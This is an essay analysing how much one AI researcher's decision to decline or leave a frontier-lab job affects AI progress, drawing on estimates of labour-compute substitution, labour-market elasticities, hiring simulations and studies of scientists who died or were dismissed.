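Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. They had better data for the first, but they point out that if it were correct, adding the size of the largest training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate. Instead, the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero.

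The data are poor for both versions. The staff counts include people in sales and operations. For many of the firms and years, the pay figures come from job postings and websites such as Glassdoor rather than company accounts. The figure for research compute is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development that year went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one.

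A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates as long as it stays the same over time. But if it changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong. The second estimate is also partly circular, because they calculated research compute from training compute and then added training compute to the regression. This probably helps explain why the regression accounts for a suspiciously high 98 per cent of the variation.

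The first estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when the paper uses only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when it calculates compute prices differently. The paper describes all the results as qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 means that researchers and compute are complements rather than substitutes. The difference matters little to a lab worried about departures, because losing half its researchers would reduce output by about 19 per cent at 0.89 and 16 per cent at 2.58. The loss becomes much larger only when σ is close to zero, as it is in the second estimate.

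### The data that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu themselves, call these findings inconclusive. They ask labs for better data, starting with an experiment in which a lab would give its teams random amounts of research labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, but a cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour each team gets instead of the number of people.

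The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice as much of both. With a labour share of 0.3 and σ = 2.58, the formula gives a gain of 27 per cent from doubling the researchers and 67 per cent from doubling the compute. At σ = 0.1, the gains are only 4 and 14 per cent, because each input is of little use without more of the other. Doubling both doubles output in either case. The gains from doubling one input differ so much between the two values of σ that even rough answers from a few dozen managers could rule out one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, if the managers know their labs well enough to answer.

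Cunningham and colleagues would also like labs to publish their spending on experiments, and to count staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers. The staff counts matter more for one person's career choice, because a lab may depend heavily on its senior scientists and very little on its junior engineers, or the reverse, and a single labour share can't show which.

### Why researchers disagree about the bottleneck

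Until labs run such experiments, the alternative is to ask researchers what limits their progress. Two groups of interviewers did this and got apparently opposite answers.

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 CSET survey of American AI researchers, which received 410 complete responses. Ninety per cent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy more or better compute. Respondents also reported rejecting and abandoning projects for lack of researchers more often than for lack of compute.

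The answers about the budget are more useful here, because asking where the next dollar should go comes close to asking whether a lab is talent-constrained. Almost everyone thinks skill was important to their best work, but that doesn't show that more skill would have helped.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company, and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply the company's mental labour by 900, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate. Most of the five named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments, so extra thinking would not produce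 an enormous speed-up.

The results differ partly because of who answered. Two-thirds of the CSET respondents who completed the survey worked at universities, and most did not train anything like a frontier model. Those who already used a lot of compute were more worried about getting enough of it. Gelles and colleagues conclude that compute currently constrains progress on large, general models, but that this affects only a small minority of AI researchers. That minority includes everyone in the Forethought interviews, and would include Ruth if she took the job. The survey is therefore weak evidence about frontier labs, despite its larger sample. CSET concluded from it that governments shouldn't treat compute as an all-purpose way to speed up AI research.

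The questions were also about different changes, one a modest doubling of a budget and the other a 900-fold increase in labour, which nobody has ever had. Even a lab that urgently needed one more researcher would run short of compute long before it had 900 copies of its staff. So Forethought's interviewees could have thought their companies were talent-constrained in the ordinary sense and still given the same answers.

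Their estimates are more informative than their choice of bottleneck. They thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster overall, although they were very unsure. The most cautious expected three years of progress to take two, while the boldest expected 60 years of progress to take three. If the pace of progress is proportional to research output and the labour share is 0.3, a gain of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labour implies a σ between about 0.7 and 1.2, well above zero and well below 2.58. In this range, losing half its researchers would reduce a lab's output by about a fifth.

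That calculation relies heavily on five people's guesses about a speculative scenario. Forethought found them through its interviewers' professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect relatively fast progress. But they had direct experience of frontier research, and one would expect a middling value if small experiments can replace some large ones but not others. One interviewee pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2, although it works on GPT-4. Others thought researchers could learn far more from the same compute by designing experiments better.

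They also distinguished between kinds of work. Adapting a finished model to a particular task uses little compute, and one of them thought a shortage of talent limited this work more than a shortage of chips. Someone who leaves a team that does it might therefore be harder to do without than someone who leaves Ruth's pretraining team, whose experiments compete for the lab's scarcest compute.

### When AI systems do part of the research

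So far, L has meant people. If AI systems can do research too, a lab can turn compute into labour by running more copies of them. This can make one researcher matter more or less.

In the simplest case, an AI researcher does everything a human one can. Whitfill and Wu model this case by adding human and AI labour together. Suppose Ruth's lab has 1,000 researchers and its AI systems do as much work as another 1,000. Her share of the labour falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. At σ = 2.58, losing her would then reduce research output by about 0.02 per cent instead of 0.03. At σ = 0.1, losing her would reduce it by almost nothing, because the lab would have far more labour than it needed to run its experiments.

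The result is different if AI systems can't do some of the tasks. Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree, and supposes that AI can do only a share of them. If AI labour is plentiful, the lab finishes those tasks quickly and then waits for its people to do the rest. However much AI labour the lab adds, its progress can't exceed a limit proportional to the number of human researchers.

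If AI can do half the tasks, Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 for how easily one task can replace another puts the ceiling on research output at about six times what the researchers could produce alone. Near that ceiling, the lab would lose about six times as much research from one departure as it would without AI. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling would be more than 300 times the researchers' unaided output, and each person who could do the remaining tenth would be extremely valuable.

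These multiples are uncertain because they depend on the 0.61 figure, which comes from a model of automation across the whole economy. Tadepalli allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. Across that range, the ceiling with half the tasks automated runs from 2 to about 59 times what people could do alone. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so a lab short of chips might never get near the ceiling.

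Whether AI makes a researcher more or less important therefore depends on whether it can do her tasks and on how much AI labour the lab can afford. In Tadepalli's model, if AI supplies as much labour as the staff and can do more than half the tasks, people and AI systems are interchangeable at the margin, so a lab that loses one researcher loses exactly one researcher's work. If AI can do fewer than half the tasks, people become the scarcer kind of worker and the lab loses more with each departure.

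Anthropic already shows signs of such a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint there as Claude wrote more of the code. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. Such a lab comes to depend more on good reviewers and less on people who mainly write routine code.

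### How much faster research has become

In 2026, the labs published several measures of how far they had automated their own work. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's stock market filing later claimed that the figure had reached 45 times by September.

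OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic tried to measure automation across its whole research effort by sorting the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by staff time, and rating how far AI had automated each. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks still need people.

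None of these figures measures research output. The Decoder describes the real gain in productivity as unclear, and a hundredfold rise is hard to interpret when nobody outside OpenAI knows the starting point. Staff surveys address productivity more directly. Anthropic's employees estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put their gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. People may misjudge their own gains, and a 2025 METR study found that AI tools made experienced software developers slower. The tools are much better now, but Cunningham and colleagues still think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

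They ask whether the gains are large enough for progress to accelerate by itself, without more people or compute. This would happen if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to bring the next one sooner. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Given recent rates of progress, they calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for this acceleration to occur.

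In February 2025, AI's effect on engineering productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between then and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if productivity quadrupled in that time, it rose by only about 9 per cent per point, and if it doubled, by about 4 per cent. So Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, though they expect the productivity gain per point to be rising.

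Tadepalli is less sure. He compares the rates at which AI becomes cheaper to run and takes on new tasks with the rate at which labs add researchers. The conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration hold in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns that this figure is not a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. Both papers are consistent with AI making research somewhat faster, and even that may be enough to change what an additional researcher is worth.

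An acceleration would also not lengthen the delay from one departure. Suppose Ruth's absence puts her lab three hours behind just before its AI systems take over the research. If nothing else changes, the lab then goes through the same sequence of models three hours late. Because each hour would bring more progress, its models at any given moment would be further behind where they would otherwise have been, which could matter in a close race with a rival.

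### How long researchers' influence may last

If AI systems come to do nearly all research, any one person's technical contribution will shrink to almost nothing. In Forethought's scenario, a lab with 1,000 employees would have the mental labour of 900,000, and Ruth's share would be about one in a million. A researcher who believes this will happen soon has reason to think her choice matters more this year than it will in a few years.

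Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Forecasters in a 2025 METR study were more cautious about a related question. The experts' median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that one broad measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median among forecasters with strong track records was 8 per cent. They gave these answers before the rapid advances of 2026, and might well give higher ones now. Cunningham and colleagues add that even if AI can automate research, labs may not use it that way immediately, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs for longer.

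The period is also likely to end at different times for different skills. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025, so judgement about what to try next may not remain a human speciality. Recent models generally outperform people on well-defined optimisation tasks, but they still fail most complex debugging problems in the labs' own tests. Ruth's work on why large training runs break down is closer to debugging, so she may keep her influence longer than a colleague who makes existing code run faster.

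## Who takes the place of a researcher who declines or leaves

If Ruth turns down the pretraining job, the lab will probably offer it to the runner-up. Suppose that is Daniel, who works at a rival lab. When he moves, the rival replaces him with Mei, from a startup. The startup then hires Tom, a physicist at a trading firm who had no plans to go into AI. The trading firm's vacancy isn't an AI job, so the chain ends there for AI research, which has lost Ruth and gained Tom.

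The chain can also end in an empty post. The startup may find that nobody as good as Mei will work for what it can pay, and decide not to replace her. The field is then one researcher short, even though Ruth's lab filled its vacancy within weeks. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes Nvidia's hiring of the team behind the startup Essential AI as part of an expected consolidation of startups. A startup that loses its people this way may never fill all their posts again.

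While a post is open, colleagues can cover for the missing person. jefftk (2012), in *Replaceability*, imagines a surgeon who retires at 47, about halfway through a career of 4,000 life-saving operations. The other surgeons work somewhat more until the hospital hires someone, and the patients still get their operations. Researchers can cover for each other too, but a lab always has more experiments to try than people to run them, so the time they spend on the missing researcher's project is probably taken from another project.

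How much research the field loses therefore depends on how often these chains end in an empty post and, when they don't, on how good the newcomers are.

### How much labour the field loses

Nobody can follow every chain, but economists can work out the average result from how employers and workers respond to pay. Let e_S be the supply elasticity and e_D the demand elasticity, which is the percentage by which labs cut the number of researchers they employ when pay rises by 1 per cent. (Economists usually write e_D as a negative number, but its absolute value is easier to use here.)

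If a field of 5,000 loses one researcher, labs want 0.02 per cent more researchers than they can get at the old pay, so they bid pay up. With e_D = 1 and e_S = 0.3, each 1 per cent rise in pay closes the gap by 1.3 per cent, because labs give up 1 per cent of their posts and newcomers add 0.3 per cent to the supply. Pay must therefore rise by 0.02/1.3, or about 0.015 per cent, which is roughly $154 on a salary of $1 million. The labs give up 0.77 of a post, and 0.23 of a newcomer joins.

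The size of the field cancels out, which leaves a simple formula:

Net loss of labour = e_D / (e_D + e_S)

The loss of 0.77 researchers per withdrawal is an average. If 1,000 researchers withdrew one at a time, the labs would end up with about 770 fewer. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies the same model to someone joining an industry and addresses the objection that no employer changes its plans because of one person. One more person usually has no effect, but occasionally leads an employer to reconsider its pay or headcount, and these rare large responses make up for the many cases in which nothing happens.

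| Situation | e_D | e_S | Net loss from one withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of posts is fixed | 0 | Any value above 0 | 0 |
| Newcomers respond strongly to pay | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Labs and newcomers respond equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Newcomers respond weakly to pay | 1 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| The number of researchers is fixed | Any value above 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of posts in medicine and law in Britain is nearly fixed, because the number of training places for doctors and barristers hardly changes. More qualified people apply than can get in, so if one drops out, another takes the place. At the opposite extreme, if nobody new can enter a field, it loses one person each time someone withdraws, however much employers pay.

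No one seems to have measured either elasticity for AI researchers, and estimates from other jobs are little help. 80,000 Hours cites a supply elasticity of 1.4 for teachers at individual Norwegian schools. For nurses at individual hospitals, one study found between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one found 0.1. With e_D = 1, the nursing figures alone would give a net loss of between 0.21 and 0.91. Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025) build differences between occupations into their labour-market model in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, so there is no standard figure to use.

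The values of 0.3 and 3 are therefore assumptions. Since new researchers take time to train, 0.3 is plausible for the first year or so after Ruth withdraws, and 3 for later years. If that's right, the field loses about three-quarters of a researcher at first and about a quarter later.

A better argument for e_D = 1 is that if labs set aside a fixed sum for researchers, a 1 per cent rise in pay means 1 per cent fewer researchers. The money that would have paid Ruth then goes into very slightly higher pay for everyone else. If labs instead fix their whole research budget and divide it between people and compute, e_D equals the labour share plus σ times the compute share, where σ is how easily compute can replace people. With a labour share of 0.3, Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ, 2.58, makes e_D about 2.1, and a σ of 0.1 makes it about 0.4. With e_S at 0.3, the net loss is then 0.88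 or 0.55 respectively. When compute is a good substitute for researchers, labs therefore give up more posts but lose less research with each one.

A small supply elasticity doesn't by itself make a person hard to replace. If labs were so determined to fill their posts that e_D was only 0.1, the net loss would be 0.25 even with e_S at 0.3, because the labs would keep raising pay until enough newcomers arrived. In this model, the labs' willingness to pay almost anything makes each researcher easier to replace, though people often cite it as proof that researchers are irreplaceable. The exception is when nobody new can come at any salary.

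### Firms that hire everyone good enough

The formula assumes that labs weigh the cost of each additional researcher. Kuhn argues in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms don't. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which he says hires as many qualified people as it can find. When someone declines a job at such a firm, nobody replaces them, and the firm has one fewer employee than it would have had. In the formula, e_D is then infinite and the net loss is 1. 80,000 Hours agrees that this can happen in highly specialised jobs, but thinks it is rare at entry level.

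Frontier labs look a bit like firms that hire everyone who is good enough. Anthropic slowed its hiring in 2024 to maintain quality, which suggests that it was hiring to a standard as well as a target number. But Paul Christiano, who later became a leading AI safety researcher, replied to Kuhn that a firm's threshold depends on how crowded its industry is. As people leave finance, the work left undone becomes more profitable and firms accept slightly weaker candidates. A recruiter may sincerely believe that the firm takes everyone good enough, but that threshold can still move over a few years with the supply of applicants. Christiano would therefore still use elasticities, even for firms like Jane Street.

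In another comment on Kuhn's essay, Todd estimates that one more person looking for work in a field adds roughly 0.2 to 0.8 of a job in an ordinary labour market. The same range should apply to the fraction of a job lost when someone withdraws, and both 0.25 and 0.77 fall within it. Todd and Kuhn disagree about how useful the idea of replaceability is, but neither thinks it reduces a person's impact to nothing in most jobs.

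### Why one lab can replace a person more easily than the field can

A lab can hire from other labs, but this doesn't add researchers to the field as a whole. If workers see all employers as interchangeable, a single firm that pays slightly more than the going rate can hire as many people as it likes, so the supply elasticity it faces is practically infinite. Frontier labs aren't that interchangeable, and unvested shares give people a reason to stay. But Axios describes the labs as a single, tightly connected ecosystem rather than a set of isolated rivals, and Daniel is available to Ruth's lab only because a competitor has already trained him.

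Suppose Ruth's lab employs 1,000 of the field's 5,000 researchers, and she leaves AI altogether. If researchers move freely between labs and every lab responds to pay in the same way, the loss of 0.77 of a researcher spreads across the labs in proportion to their size. Her own lab loses about 0.15 of a researcher, and its rivals together lose about 0.62. Her manager can honestly tell her that her departure will hardly affect the lab, because most of the loss falls on other companies.

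So her departure also barely changes the race between the labs, since each slows by about the same percentage. In practice, her own lab will be worse off for some months while it looks for Daniel.

It also matters where the last person in the chain comes from. If Tom comes from a trading firm, AI research gains at the expense of trading. If he comes from a university group that studies the risks of AI, Ruth's refusal to do capabilities work has drawn someone else out of safety work. The formula counts people who enter a field but doesn't show what they gave up.

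The same reasoning applies to the safety job. 80,000 Hours thinks a person who joins a charity adds more than half a job, because charity workers care about the cause and won't leave the sector over slightly lower pay. Safety researchers may be similar, in which case Ruth would mostly add to their number. But if the lab has a fixed headcount for its safety team, she would take a place that someone else would have had, and her contribution would depend on how much better she is than that person.

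### How much worse the runner-up is

The discussion so far has assumed that one researcher is as good as another. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have argued for years about how much an employer loses when its first choice turns down the job. Many applicants for competitive jobs assume that at least one of their hundreds of rivals must be just as good, but employers often say that their favourite was far ahead of everyone else.

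80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tests both views by simulating random applicants in a spreadsheet. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the tails are thin and nobody is ten times better than anyone else. The gap between the two best applicants then shrinks as more people apply, levelling out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, as income roughly does, the tail is heavy, with some people many times better than the rest. The gap then grows as more people apply, because a larger pool is more likely to contain someone extraordinary.

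The table illustrates the difference, with a typical applicant's output set at 1. In the thin-tailed case, output has a standard deviation of 0.15. In the heavy-tailed case, the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 1, as in the spreadsheet. Each entry uses the average position of the best and second-best people in a random sample of that size.

| Applicants | Thin tails: best, runner-up | Runner-up's share of the best | Heavy tails: best, runner-up | Runner-up's share of the best |
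|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23, 1.15 | 93% | 4.7, 2.7 | 58% |
| 100 | 1.38, 1.32 | 96% | 12.3, 8.6 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 1.49, 1.44 | 97% | 25.6, 19.2 | 75% |

80,000 Hours concludes that when ability varies this much, the top candidate becomes less replaceable as more people apply. That is true in absolute terms, because her lead over the runner-up grows from about 2 typical applicants' work in a pool of 10 to more than 6 in a pool of 1,000. But the runner-up's output also rises from 58 to 75 per cent of hers, so a larger fraction of what she does would have happened without her. That fraction shows how far to discount her apparent impact, and in both cases it rises as more people apply.

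The result also depends on how heavy the tail is. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.4 instead of 1, the absolute gap stays about the same however many people apply. 80,000 Hours is very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. Some evidence suggests that output is normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine. The organization suspects that academic research has a heavier tail, but warns that measures such as citation counts probably exaggerate the differences.

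Real applicants aren't a random sample either, because people who would be bad at pretraining don't apply and chief executives recruit the most famous researchers directly. Both effects make the top applicants more alike than they are in the spreadsheet.

This assumes that the employer can tell who is best. When 80,000 Hours added errors to the employer's judgement, so that a candidate might look less than half as good as she was or more than twice as good, the gaps shrank. Suppose the correlation between a lab's assessments and real ability is 0.5, where 1 is perfect judgement and 0 is guesswork. With 100 applicants and heavy tails, the runner-up is then 84 per cent as productive as the first choice on average, up from 70 per cent with perfect judgement. With thin tails, the figure is 98 per cent. The runner-up is the better of the two in roughly 44 rounds out of 100.

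Labs also hire many people at once. If a lab makes ten offers from a pool of 100 and one person declines, the offer goes to the eleventh candidate, whoever declined. In the spreadsheet's heavy-tailed case, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. So if Ruth was tenth, the lab loses almost nothing. If she was first, it replaces someone who does the work of about 12 typical applicants with someone who does the work of 3 or 4. Ruth doesn't know her rank, but her reputation suggests that she is closer to tenth than to first.

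When a researcher leaves, the field can lose much more work than her own lab does. Suppose Ruth leaves and her lab replaces her with Daniel from a rival lab, which replaces him with Mei from a startup, which replaces her with Tom, who is new to AI. If Ruth would do 100 units of work a year, Daniel 96, Mei 90 and Tom 50, Ruth's lab loses 4 units, the rival loses 6 and the startup loses 40. The total is 50, which is Ruth's output minus Tom's. However many people move along the chain, the field loses the difference in output between the person who left and the person who came in, or all of her work if nobody came in. Someone who compares herself only with the runner-up will underestimate the field's loss, often by a lot.

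### Does 80,000 Hours' reply hold up?

In its guide to working at frontier labs, 80,000 Hours responds to the replaceability argument, which holds that someone else would do the job if you turned it down. It says that although hiring is imperfect, an offer is a reason to believe you would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. It adds that more talent means more work gets done, that labs seem short of talent, and that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. It also makes a moral point about doing harm oneself, which doesn't depend on who else would take the job.

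The claim about the offer is right, because even a lab with mediocre judgement will on average prefer the better candidate. But in the thin-tailed case with 100 applicants, the difference is only about 4 per cent, or 2 per cent if the lab judges candidates poorly. If only the lab's next hire mattered, the critics would be nearly right.

The point about the supply of talent is stronger because it applies to the whole field. Unless the number of posts is fixed, one more researcher means more research. Under the assumptions above, the formula gives an increase of between a quarter and three-quarters of a researcher, which is enough to refute the claim that refusing a job changes nothing. 80,000 Hours noted in its earlier retraction that half of a large amount of harm is still a large amount.

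A net loss of 0.25 instead of 0.77 cuts a person's effect by about two-thirds, so the difficulty of modelling replaceability is a weak reason to ignore it. A better reason is that other uncertainties are much larger. Ruth doesn't know whether her work at the lab would do good or harm, and a mistake about that would reverse her conclusion, while a mistake about replaceability would only change the size of the effect she estimates.

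80,000 Hours also suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. This is good advice for a charity with one vacancy and few competitors. At a frontier lab, the answer will mostly cover whether the lab can find a replacement. Recruiters have no reason to know what happens at the end of the chain of job moves that hiring the replacement starts.

### A rough estimate of the delay

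The same guide quotes an anonymous adviser who estimated one person's contribution. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person working on AI capabilities increases the total by 1/6,000. The adviser thought this small enough for a person worried about AI risk to take such a job for the experience. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical work. The estimate is a reasonable start, but it leaves out compute, differences in ability and whether someone else would have taken the job.

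An estimate that includes them needs four inputs, and all four are assumptions:

- 5,000 researchers work at the frontier. Nobody publishes a count, and the answer depends on who counts as a researcher.
- The person who leaves is five times as productive as the average researcher.
- The labour share is 0.3, so 1 per cent less labour means 0.3 per cent less research.
- The net loss after replacement is 0.77.

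This person is treated in the formula as five average researchers, so she supplies 5/5,000, or 0.1 per cent, of the field's labour. Multiplying by 0.77 gives a net loss of 0.077 per cent, and multiplying that by 0.3 gives a fall in research output of about 0.023 per cent. If she is away for a year, the field ends it about two hours behind, since a year has 8,760 hours. Her absence draws in a little more than one average newcomer.

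| Change to the assumptions | Delay from a year's absence |
|---|---|
| None | 2 hours |
| She is only as productive as the average | 24 minutes |
| She is 100 times as productive as the average | 40 hours |
| Net loss of 0.25 | 40 minutes |
| Labour share of 0.1 | 40 minutes |
| Field of 1,000 researchers | 10 hours |
| Field of 20,000 researchers | 30 minutes |
| 100 times as productive, field of 1,000, no replacement | 11 days |
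| Average productivity, field of 20,000, labour share of 0.1, net loss of 0.25 | 40 seconds |

Productivity matters most because it could plausibly vary by a factor of 100, while the net loss can't exceed 1. In *Vim vs. VSCode*, a page of forum comments mostly about other things, Coelho asks whether AI researchers' contributions follow the 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the people do four-fifths of the work. If they do, and the same pattern continues all the way up, the top 24 people in a field of 5,000 do nearly half of the work and average 100 times the mean. Nobody has shown that the rule holds at frontier labs. If it does, most researchers' productivity is well below average, and so is their effect on the pace of AI.

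Ruth is probably not 100 times as productive as the average researcher. If she is about average, her year away delays the field by 24 minutes. Someone five times as productive would delay a field of constant size by only about eight hours over ten years, if the net loss was 77% of that person's work in the first year and 25% in each year after that.

The estimate leaves out several things, some of which would make it smaller. One is that researchers duplicate effort when many of them work in parallel, which Whitfill and Wu allow for. The discussion in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* treats an exponent of 0.4 as a strong version of this penalty, so 50 times as many workers get results only about 5 times as fast. With that exponent, the estimate falls from two hours to about 50 minutes.

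Other omissions would make the estimated delay larger. Axios notes that the most coveted researchers have judgement about which ideas to pursue and can attract other good people. A researcher who steers a team of 50 away from a useless project may save far more labour than she supplies. In principle her productivity figure should include this, but no one knows how to measure it. Her departure may also lead colleagues to leave. If each departure led to an average of 0.5 more, one resignation would eventually result in two departures in total. This would double the delay only if the colleagues also left the field, and the departures that make the news, such as Shazeer's and Jumper's, are mostly moves between labs.

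## What happened to research when leading scientists were lost

The two-hour estimate also assumes that a researcher's colleagues work as well after she leaves as they did before. They might do worse without her to suggest ideas and catch their mistakes, or better if she had been steering everyone towards her own approach.

To learn how losing a leading scientist affects research, economists have studied sudden deaths and political purges. They call these events natural experiments because the losses have little to do with how well the research was going, so the effects can be measured almost as in a trial. Ordinary departures can't settle the question because people often leave groups that are already in trouble, which makes it easy to blame the departure for the decline.

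### Co-authors of scientists who died suddenly

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly. They started with 10,349 elite scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, chosen for large grants, many citations, prizes and similar achievements. They kept those who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research, and dropped anyone whose colleagues could have expected the death. The remaining 112 had written papers with 5,267 people who held posts at American medical schools.

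Azoulay and colleagues matched nearly all of these co-authors with a scientist who had worked with a star who was still alive. The two scientists in each pair had similar career ages, past output and histories of work with their star. The researchers then compared how much each group's output changed, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. If, for example, the bereaved co-authors' output fell by 10 per cent and the other group's by 3 per cent, the deaths would account for about 7 percentage points of the fall.

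The bereaved co-authors' output fell by 8.2 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by 5.3 per cent not counting papers they wrote with the star. The fall became statistically clear after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovery. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned invented dates of death to the comparison group and found no effect.

The average star had 47 co-authors, so a 5.3 per cent loss in their output equalled roughly what two and a half of them would have produced. The stars had published about 1.6 times as many papers as the average co-author, so on this rough count a star's co-authors together lost more output than the star would have added.

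Losing a collaborator on current projects doesn't explain most of this. On average, nine years had passed since the co-author's last paper with the star, and close or recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than the rest. The stars also don't seem to have mattered mainly as patrons. Co-authors lost no more when the star had sat on a panel that awards government medical research grants, or when they had once been the star's students. Working at the same institution made no clear difference either.

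Similarity of ideas did seem to matter. The regression coefficients imply a fall of about 17 per cent for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, against 6 or 7 per cent for the others, although the difference is only just statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas they couldn't replace. They call their evidence for this circumstantial and could not rule out some kinds of patronage, such as influence over journal editors, as an explanation.

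The losses were also larger when the star was more eminent. By the same kind of calculation, co-authors whose star was in the most cited quarter lost about 11 per cent, while the other co-authors lost about 3 per cent. The evidence for this difference is statistically weaker, but it led Azoulay and colleagues to expect much smaller effects from the death of a less distinguished scientist. Ruth is not yet in the top 5 per cent of her profession.

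### The newcomers who follow

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied whole subfields, so they could see whether people other than the star's co-authors took up the star's subject. Their sample was 452 star life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. About half died after a long illness and about four in ten died suddenly.

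The study defined subfields by taking each paper that a star who died had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and collecting the papers that PubMed, a government database of medical research, ranks as most similar in content. The method ignores who worked with whom and who cited whom. It produced 3,076 very narrow subfields, averaging about 76 papers each by the time of the death. The comparison group was 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who were still alive.

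After a star scientist died, former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, and other researchers published 8.6 per cent more. Because co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, the total rose by about 5 per cent, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Research grants followed the same pattern. The increase among other researchers grew over time and fully offset the decline among co-authors within five years.

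The 20.7 per cent fall covers only papers in the star's own subfields, while the 5 to 8 per cent fall in *Superstar Extinction* covers everything the co-authors published. Both figures could be right if many co-authors moved on to other topics.

Much of the new work was good, judging by citations. The number of outsiders' papers among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not increase. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different literature, and the growth came from papers that cited nothing from the subfield. Most of the newcomers came from other fields, and few had been the star's rivals in the subfield.

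Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, since most of them entered after the death of an especially accomplished scientist. Fewer entered where the star's collaborators were a tight-knit group or held positions that let them restrict funding and publication.

The 5 per cent increase does not show that a subfield is better off without its star. The counts exclude the star's own papers, both before and after the death, so if the star had been writing more than about one in twenty of the subfield's papers, total output still fell. The newcomers also left other work to come, as Tom left the trading firm, and the study does not measure what their old fields lost.

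### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

The dismissals of the 1930s are a closer parallel to resignations than deaths are, because many of the dismissed scientists kept working elsewhere. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934 German universities had dismissed about 15 per cent of their researchers, Albert Einstein and John von Neumann among them. Some departments lost many people and others lost none, so economists could compare the two groups.

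Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, collected records of every physicist, chemist and mathematician at Germany's 33 universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938. Neither the number nor the quality of the colleagues a department lost had a detectable effect on how much the remaining scientists published, even among those in the same specialism as those lost. This is evidence against the idea that scientists publish more because they learn from colleagues in their department.

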